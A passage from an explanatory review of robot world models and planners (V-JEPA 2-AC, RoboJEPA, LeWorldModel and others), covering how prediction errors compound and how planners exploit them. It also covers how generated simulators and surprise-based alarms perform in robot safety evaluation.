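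V-JEPA 2-AC is sensitive to camera position. The arm's commands use the robot's own coordinates, so the model has to infer from the image which way is forward, often without the robot's base in view. Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand before settling on one. They later moved the arm at random, with the camera at different angles, and calculated which action the model would infer from each pair of frames. The inferred directions were rotated by an amount that depended almost linearly on the camera's angle. The average error was 1.6 centimetres for movements of about 5 centimetres. A robot could measure this rotation from a few random movements and correct for it, but the researchers didn't do this in their experiments. The robot still came within 4 centimetres of its target in the reaching tests because it took a new image after every action.

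### Planning from a single picture

Pick-and-place is much harder without the intermediate pictures. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gave a V-JEPA 2-AC planner only a picture of the final scene, and the planner failed all 100 trials. The planner favours actions that immediately make the scene look more like the goal. If the picture shows the gripper next to a cup at the cup's destination, moving the empty gripper straight there improves the match, while going to fetch the cup first makes it worse.

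To solve this, the paper adds a second model that predicts further ahead in a single step. This model plans with compressed actions, each summarising a stretch of movement in four numbers. The first state it predicts on the way to the goal becomes the ordinary planner's target, replacing the picture a person would have supplied. With this addition, the robot succeeded in 70% of trials with the cup and 60% with the box. Success at opening and closing drawers rose from 30% to 70%. *H-JEPA* (2026) trains such a hierarchy as one system, with a separate representation at each level, and also reports better results than single-level planning with much less computation.

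Meta's latest model in this line relies on scale instead. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. It used the frozen encoder from *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, 2026) because predictors using V-JEPA 2's encoder had not improved predictably with scale. The table shows success rates on a real Franka arm. RoboJEPA received one goal picture, while the two VLAs received written instructions.

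| Model | Grasp | Lift | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion parameters | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion parameters | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| π₀-FAST (VLA) | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π₀.₅ (VLA) | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The VLAs were better at the hardest task and much worse at the easier ones. Zholus and colleagues suspect this is because verbs such as "lift" are rare in Droid, which is mostly pick-and-place. A planner given a goal picture avoids that problem, but someone has to produce the picture. The researchers made theirs by moving the robot and placing the object by hand.

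*Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the predicted future with a written description of the task instead of a picture. Its planner solved 87% of 288 simulated tasks with new instructions, compared with an average of 22% for ten VLAs. On a real Franka arm, it completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place steps. The researchers tested each step separately, so this figure doesn't measure how often the robot would finish a longer job.

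### Small models and imagined practice

Planning doesn't require a large model. *LeWorldModel* has 15 million parameters and learns its encoder and predictor together, from recordings of one simulated task at a time. Its training adds two terms:

prediction error + λ × (departure of the representations from a bell-shaped distribution)

The second term keeps the encoder from giving the same output for every input, which V-JEPA prevents with a slowly updated copy of the encoder. LeWorldModel summarises each frame in a single list of 192 numbers. This lets it finish planning in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

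In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. LeWorldModel succeeded in 96% of trials, DINO-WM in 92%, and PLDM, an earlier model that also learns from pixels, in 78%. The difference between the first two is only two of the 50 test cases. Planning scores also depend heavily on the search method used with the model. When basic gradient descent replaced the cross-entropy method, LeWorldModel's success fell to 26%. With Adam, a better gradient method, LeWorldModel scored 84% and PLDM 80%, which narrowed the gap between them from 18 points to 4.

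An agent can also do the searching in advance. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, an agent that learns from reward inside its own model of the video game Minecraft. This trains a policy, a network that chooses actions directly from visual input. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since updated), an overview of the field, the model learned from 2,500 hours of human play, with the players' keyboard and mouse actions. The policy first imitated those players and then practised entirely inside the model. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game without any live play during training. Its model runs more slowly than earlier Dreamer models, but the trained agent doesn't have to search before each action.

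Some robot systems also combine video prediction with a policy. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* describes a group of "world action models", which are built on video generators and produce predicted video and robot actions together. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) predicts future representations, as V-JEPA does, and passes information from those predictions to a network that generates the actions. Such systems can act much faster than a planner that generates a video for every candidate plan, but they have to learn which actions to take, while a planner needs only a model and a goal.

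### How small errors grow

How quickly errors build up over a rollout depends on the situation. Suppose each step adds an error of e and multiplies the existing error by g. After n steps, the total is

e × (gⁿ − 1) / (g − 1)

or simply e × n if g is 1. With e at 1 millimetre and 16 steps, the total is 16 millimetres if old errors stay the same size and 87 millimetres if they grow by 20% a step. If they shrink by 20% a step, it stays below 5 millimetres. Errors shrink when a cup slides into a corner, where it ends up in the same place after slightly different pushes. They grow when a cup is near the edge of a table.

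*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* shows this effect on real robot footage by comparing an ordinary model with a longer-range one. To predict two seconds ahead, the ordinary model took up to 16 steps and the longer-range model took one. The ordinary model was more accurate up to one second ahead, but less accurate beyond about one and a half. In the same study, DINO-WM's success on Push-T fell from 84% to 55% and then 17% as the goal moved from 25 to 50 and 75 time steps away. With a hierarchy, it fell only from 89% to 61%. Some of the decline comes from the search, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

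Training a model on its own rollouts also helps. Zholus and colleagues placed a kitchen appliance between a simulated arm and its target, so the arm had to move around it. With models trained on two-step rollouts, planning improved only weakly with training compute, and a model with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. They then used ten-step rollouts and some higher-resolution video in the last phase of training. Larger models now did clearly better, while those below 300 million parameters mostly left the arm stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. Since the resolution also changed, the longer rollouts may not account for all of the improvement.

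### How a planner exploits errors

A planner tends to choose actions whose predicted results are too optimistic, because it picks the best of many predictions. Suppose 800 candidate actions would all leave a cup 10 centimetres from the goal, and the model's predictions of that distance have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. The lowest predicted distance will be about 6.8 centimetres, but the action chosen will still leave the cup 10 centimetres away.

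In that example the planner loses nothing, because all the actions are equally good. It does lose when the model is less reliable about some actions than others. Suppose ten of the 800 actions are unlike anything in the training data, and the model's prediction errors for these have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. The planner will then choose one of the ten about 95% of the time, although they are only about 1% of the candidates. If these actions also tend to knock the cup over, the robot will often do so. A wider search makes this more likely. Looking again after each action helps less than it does with compounding errors, because the model may be wrong about the same actions next time.

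Designers guard against this by restricting the search. Assran and colleagues capped each movement at about 13 centimetres because larger ones were unusual in the training data. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* limits its compressed actions to the range that occurred in training. These limits also prevent the robot from discovering good actions outside the permitted range.

Video models can also overestimate how often actions succeed because their training data contains few failures. *ProWorld* (2026) used a video model to predict the success rates of robot policies. Based on the study's fitted lines, a policy that actually succeeded 10% of the time would have a predicted success rate of 26%. With recordings of failures added to the training data, the prediction was 19%. A model trained on few examples of a gripper missing a cup may show the cup rising with the gripper whether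 or not the fingers closed on it, which would give a planner using the model no basis for choosing a careful grip over a careless one.

### Do better predictions make better plans?

Zholus and colleagues found that, in the RoboJEPA family of models, prediction error closely tracked planning performance when the robot arm only had to reach a position, with or without an object in its grip. They propose using prediction error as a substitute for many expensive robot trials. On the obstacle task, however, the link was weak until they changed the training. Their simulated pushing task counts any movement of the object towards its target as a success, yet no model succeeded until it had used roughly 10²² arithmetic operations in training, about a hundred times more than models needed to start reaching positions. The researchers think they are now close to what their data can support, and that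 further progress will depend more on varied robot recordings than on larger models.

Comparisons between different kinds of model are less encouraging, because a model that does better on other tests can still plan worse. *LeWorldModel* includes a simple task in which an agent has to go through a door into another room. Linear probes recovered the agent's position more accurately from LeWorldModel's representation than from DINO-WM's, yet DINO-WM planned better. DINO-WM also planned best in a task where an arm moves a cube, but its surprise score did not rise significantly when the cube teleported, while LeWorldModel's did. Robots rarely have to plan around objects that teleport, so a model can fail that test and still predict what a planner needs.

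A robot can also choose the wrong action because the score it uses to compare predictions with the goal is misleading, even if every prediction is correct. *Slot-JEPA* (2026), which represents a scene as a set of separate objects, completed 86.1% of simulated arm tasks, compared with 35.2% for a planner based on V-JEPA 2.1. Replacing only the V-JEPA 2.1 planner's predictor raised its success to 58.3%. Prediction alone can't explain the rest of the gap. Distances to the goal calculated from real images, with no prediction involved, still matched the gripper's true distance less closely in the comparison models than in Slot-JEPA.

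Visual quality is an even weaker guide to whether a robot can plan with a model. *World-in-World* (2025) tested video models in a closed loop, where an agent acts on the model's predictions, observes the result and plans again. Visual quality did not guarantee success, and whether the video followed the proposed action mattered more. If the robot proposes pushing the cup to the right and the video shows it sliding left, the planner can't use the video, however good it looks. Further training on recordings that included actions helped more than switching to a better video generator. Using more computation for each decision also helped.

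*WorldArena* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models. Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 had the best visual quality but showed only limited gains on measures that matter for robots, where specialised models tended to do better. *RoboWM-Bench*, described in *From Generation to Simulation*, tests models more directly by extracting the robot's movements from a generated video and carrying them out to see whether they accomplish the task. This catches videos in which a cup ends up in the right place by a route that no robot arm could follow.

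### Must a capable agent have a world model?

VLAs choose actions without an explicit model of what those actions will do, but they might still have learned an implicit one. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that they must have under certain conditions. The environment must have a finite number of states and fixed rules, every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent must see the current state. The agent must also come close to the best possible success rate on a wide range of goals, including goals with many steps. Its choices for all these goals are then enough to work out the approximate probability of each result of each action.

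The proof works by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose a certain push tips over a cup 30% of the time. The agent can aim for at most k falls in 100 pushes, or for more than k, and its first action shows which it has chosen. A perfect agent chooses "at most k" when k is 30 or higher and "more than k" when k is 29 or lower. The value of k where it switches therefore gives an estimate of the 30%, even if nobody designed the agent to calculate probabilities. The estimate is more precise with longer goals and less precise if the agent often fails.

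With only one push, the same method shows only whether a fall is more likely than not. Richens and colleagues show that an agent that is competent only at such immediate goals doesn't need to have a world model, because it has to know which action is best but not how likely each result is. Success at a short grasping task is therefore weak evidence that a robot has a predictive model, unless its designers built one in.

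Real robots don't meet the theorem's original conditions, because a camera shows only part of the scene. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents with incomplete information, but it still requires competence across many goals, which is demanding. In Zholus and colleagues' tests, π₀.₅ succeeded at 53% of pick-and-place trials and never lifted an object when told to, so we can't infer from the theorem that it contains an accurate model of what its actions do.

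## What can these tests contribute to safety evaluation?

A model that predicts the results of a robot's actions can help people evaluate the robot as well as help the robot plan. Engineers can let a policy act in a generated world and count its mistakes without risking physical damage, or run the model alongside a working robot and treat footage that differs from its predictions as a warning. Evaluators may also want to use physics tests to infer what a robot can do and whether it will do it safely.

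### Testing robots in generated worlds

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Veo 2 generator on robot recordings. The generator predicts the images from a robot's four cameras, given a starting scene and a series of arm positions. A policy uses these images to choose its next movements, the generator predicts the result, and this loop continues for eight seconds. The Google DeepMind team compared eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. They then ran the same tests on real robots. The whole study included more than 1,600 real trials.

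The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated with the real ones, but the predictions were too low. A high correlation doesn't rule out this kind of error. If three policies really succeed 50%, 70% and 90% of the time and a simulator predicts 25%, 35% and 45%, the correlation is 1 although every prediction is half the true figure. A correct ranking is enough to choose which policy to develop further, but deciding whether that policy fails rarely enough to work near people also requires accurate success rates.

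Other simulators err in the opposite direction. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that simulated success rates correlated strongly with real ones on four tasks but were slightly too high. Its tests started from scenes within the range the simulator had trained on. *RoboWorld* (2026) closely reproduced the order of eight policies on a real-world leaderboard, and the match improved with more trials.

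Engineers can't always correct a biased simulator by adding a fixed amount. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared two video models with a physics simulator, using eight policies that succeeded between 29% and 85% of the time. The paper's own model was off by 2.8 points on average. A version of Wan2.2 was off by 8.3 points on average but underestimated the three best policies by 12 to 18 points, so it would be least reliable for choosing among the strongest candidates.

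Policies that differ this much are fairly easy to rank. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with five policies and 20 two-armed tasks in a physics simulator. Within tasks, the best of seven world models had an average correlation of 0.60 with the simulator's success rates, and the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. Running the physics simulator a second time gave a correlation of 0.94, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the poor results. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the generated world.

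*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that simulated rankings of six driving policies matched tests in real vehicles, with correlations of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The correlations are presumably negative because the two scales run in opposite directions. With only six policies, the 95% confidence interval around −0.84 runs from about −0.98 to −0.09. Still, both metrics measure dangerous behaviour, which an overall success rate can hide.

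### How a simulator can hide rare hazards

Because robot recordings contain few failures, a model trained on them may predict success too often. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with actions that should fail, such as gripping too lightly or letting go too early. It compared a small version of the DreamDojo world model before and after further training on robot recordings that mostly showed successes. After the training, the model showed 92% of ordinary tasks being completed, up from 14%, but it showed a failure for only 23% of the actions that should fail, down from 49%. Part of this drop may be less worrying, because a model that rarely shows any success will get some failures right by default. Even so, the trained model showed about three-quarters of the actions that should fail as successes.

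This makes a clean safety record hard to interpret. If a robot has no accidents in 1,000 independent real trials, we can be 95% confident that its accident rate is below about 0.3%. If a simulator shows only a quarter of the accidents that would really happen, the same record in simulation lets us conclude only that the real rate is below about 1.2%. If the simulator never shows a certain kind of accident, we can't learn how often that kind happens even from a million simulated trials.

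Simulators can also miss the point at which a reliable policy becomes unreliable. Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes to a scene that had a large effect on success. When they turned a bottle by a further 20 degrees, one policy's success rate fell from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Across 60 such pairs of scenes, 95% of the models' predictions understated the change in success rate. The researchers had picked pairs with large changes in success, so an inaccurate model would usually understate them, but those are also the changes a safety evaluator most needs to find.

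The models' simulations often showed the wrong cause of failure as well. In one task, a policy failed to grasp a small block in 66% of runs and failed while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo's simulation, the figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who trusted the simulation would have tried to fix the policy's placing, when grasping caused more of the failures.

Designers can make up for the shortage of rare events by generating them. The driving simulator that Waymo (2026) built on Genie 3 can produce a tornado or an elephant on the road, with matching camera and lidar data. Engineers could hardly stage such situations, but even if the elephant looks realistic, the simulator may still mispredict how it will move or whether the car will stop in time. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a way to reduce this risk, in which a video model generates only what the car's sensors would record and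 separate software handles the traffic and physics.

Choromanski and colleagues also searched for hazards by editing dangerous objects and people into pictures of the robot's workspace. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed the lid on a pair of scissors when told to close a laptop. When the researchers rebuilt these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

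Generated worlds are most useful for this kind of search because engineers can check on hardware each hazard the search finds. But the published examples don't show how many hazards the simulator missed. Choromanski and colleagues note that the simulator still models contact between small objects poorly and sometimes makes objects appear from nowhere.

### Surprise as an alarm

Nothing physically impossible happens outside a laboratory test, so a high surprise score during operation means the model predicted badly, perhaps because the scene is unfamiliar, a sensor is faulty or the event was hard to foresee. The score can also stay low during a dangerous event. If a knife slides off a table above someone's foot, a good model will predict that it falls, so its prediction error will be low.

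Even an alarm that responds to the right events can be wrong most of the time if those events are rare. Suppose 10 of a robot's 1,000 jobs involve a dangerous event, and the alarm detects 90% of these and goes off in 10% of the safe jobs. It will go off in 9 dangerous jobs and 99 safe ones, so only 9 of 108 alarms, about 8%, will be real. In general,

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

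where p is the share of jobs with a dangerous event, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

| Dangerous jobs | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 10% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1% | 47.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few dangerous events. Whether 8% is good enough depends on how disruptive each alarm is. If the robot only pauses while someone glances at a screen, twelve alarms for each real danger may be acceptable, but if each one stops a production line, operators will soon switch the system off.

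False-alarm rates are also easy to misread, because they can be per job or per check. If a monitor checks once a second and gives a false alarm on one check in 1,000, about 45% of ten-minute jobs will have at least one false alarm, assuming its errors are independent.

### Results from working robots

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested a failure alarm on recordings of a two-armed robot that a technician controlled remotely to handle cables in a data centre. They trained a small world model only on normal runs. The model predicts a range of possible next states, and the alarm score is the width of that range, which represents the model's uncertainty. They set the alarm threshold using scores from other normal runs.

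The uncertainty alarm correctly classified 95.1% of failures, mostly dropped cables, and 87.9% of normal runs. An alarm based on the model's prediction error, the usual measure of surprise, caught 87.5% of failures. If one run in 100 failed, about 7% of the uncertainty alarms would signal real failures. The percentages are also very imprecise, because each test had nine failed runs and seven normal ones, and the results are averaged over different ways of dividing a small set of recordings. Uncertainty rose before one cable fell, while the grippers still held it, which is encouraging for early warning. But it also rose during harmless attempts to grab the cable, which were rare in the training data.

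In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) used prediction error to check whether an inspection robot had a good view of a gauge. They trained one model on good views and another on known kinds of bad view. When both models predicted a video badly, for example because of glare or blur, the system labeled it an anomaly. On 135 test videos, it labeled about 91% of each group correctly. With a higher threshold, the figures fell to 76% for good views, 89% for known failures and 77% for anomalies. The researchers compared several scores and thresholds on these same videos, so the best result is probably a little optimistic. They also ran the system with a Boston Dynamics Spot robot. Each decision took about three minutes, mainly because the models ran on a remote computer, which is fast enough for rereading a gauge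 but too slow for preventing a collision.

A failure alarm can also score well merely by waiting, because many robot tests end a run as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failing run continue until time runs out. *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared FIPER, a failure monitor that uses camera images and the policy's actions, with a clock that has no sensors and goes off after a set time. On a block-pushing task, the clock had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes) of 97.1%, against 71.2% for FIPER. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of the five tasks. In a separate experiment with another policy, changing only the rule for ending a run raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50% to 96.5%.

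FIPER did no worse than an alarm based only on elapsed time on a measure that rewards early alarms, so it does more than track time. But among block-pushing runs still in progress at the same moment, it was no better than chance at predicting failure. FIPER isn't a world model, but differences in run length could also distort tests of world-model alarms. Ward and colleagues scored each run by its highest value, and the runs lasted between 18 seconds and three minutes, so longer runs had more chances to trigger the alarm. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by trimming their videos to equal length.

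Surprise may be more useful where a false alarm does little harm. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) uses it in simulated driving to decide which sensor readings to ignore. If one of several cameras produces corrupted images, the car can briefly drive without that camera, and discarding a good image by mistake matters little. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes another use, in which a separate world model checks a robot's movements against its own predictions as the robot moves.

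### What a test score shows about a robot

A low score on a surprise test doesn't show that a robot can't plan. The test may involve events that don't matter for the robot's task, such as the teleporting cube that didn't reliably surprise DINO-WM. The robot may also use other components, such as a new predictor trained on its own movements or a language model that works out what should happen. Hristov and colleagues state that their tests of prediction error do not estimate any general limit on planning. An evaluator who took a low score as proof that a robot couldn't do something dangerous could be badly wrong.

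A high score doesn't prove that a robot is safe either. A robot might correctly predict that closing a laptop on a pair of scissors will crack the screen, and close it anyway because its planner scores only whether the lid is shut. A model that is accurate on average can also still make a few large errors, and a planner tends to pick actions that exploit them. To find out whether the robot is safe around laptops and scissors, an evaluator has to test it on that task or a close simulation of it.

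Scores can mislead if a model has trained on the test. On IntPhys 2, a model that memorised the answers to one pair in five and guessed the rest would score 60%, above V-JEPA 2's 57.5%, without any knowledge of physics. Keeping the answers private protects against this, but researchers can still choose the settings that work best on the test. Li and colleagues measured the effect of this for FIPER by choosing its settings on half of the test runs and scoring it on the other half. Its time-weighted accuracy, which gives more credit for early alarms, fell by 4 points on average and by 15 on one task.

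### Safety benchmarks and validation projects

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether AI models recognise physical danger, using real scenes and injury reports from hospitals. Its second version adds video and questions about physical constraints. Choromanski and colleagues point out that such benchmarks aren't interactive, since a model only answers questions about text, images or video. A model might correctly answer that closing a laptop on scissors can break the screen, but still do it when controlling a robot. The researchers recommend large-scale testing in simulation and careful, small-scale testing on hardware.

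Waymo says its generated scenarios create "a more rigorous safety benchmark" for its cars. Wayve, a British self-driving company, makes the stronger claim that tests in its GAIA-3 model closely matched real driving in early studies, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. In a project called DriveSafeSim, which the UK government funds, Wayve and the University of Warwick are working to validate models of this kind. For safety, the validation would need to cover near misses and collisions as well as ordinary driving, because a simulator could match thousands of uneventful journeys and still show a car stopping in time when the real one would not.
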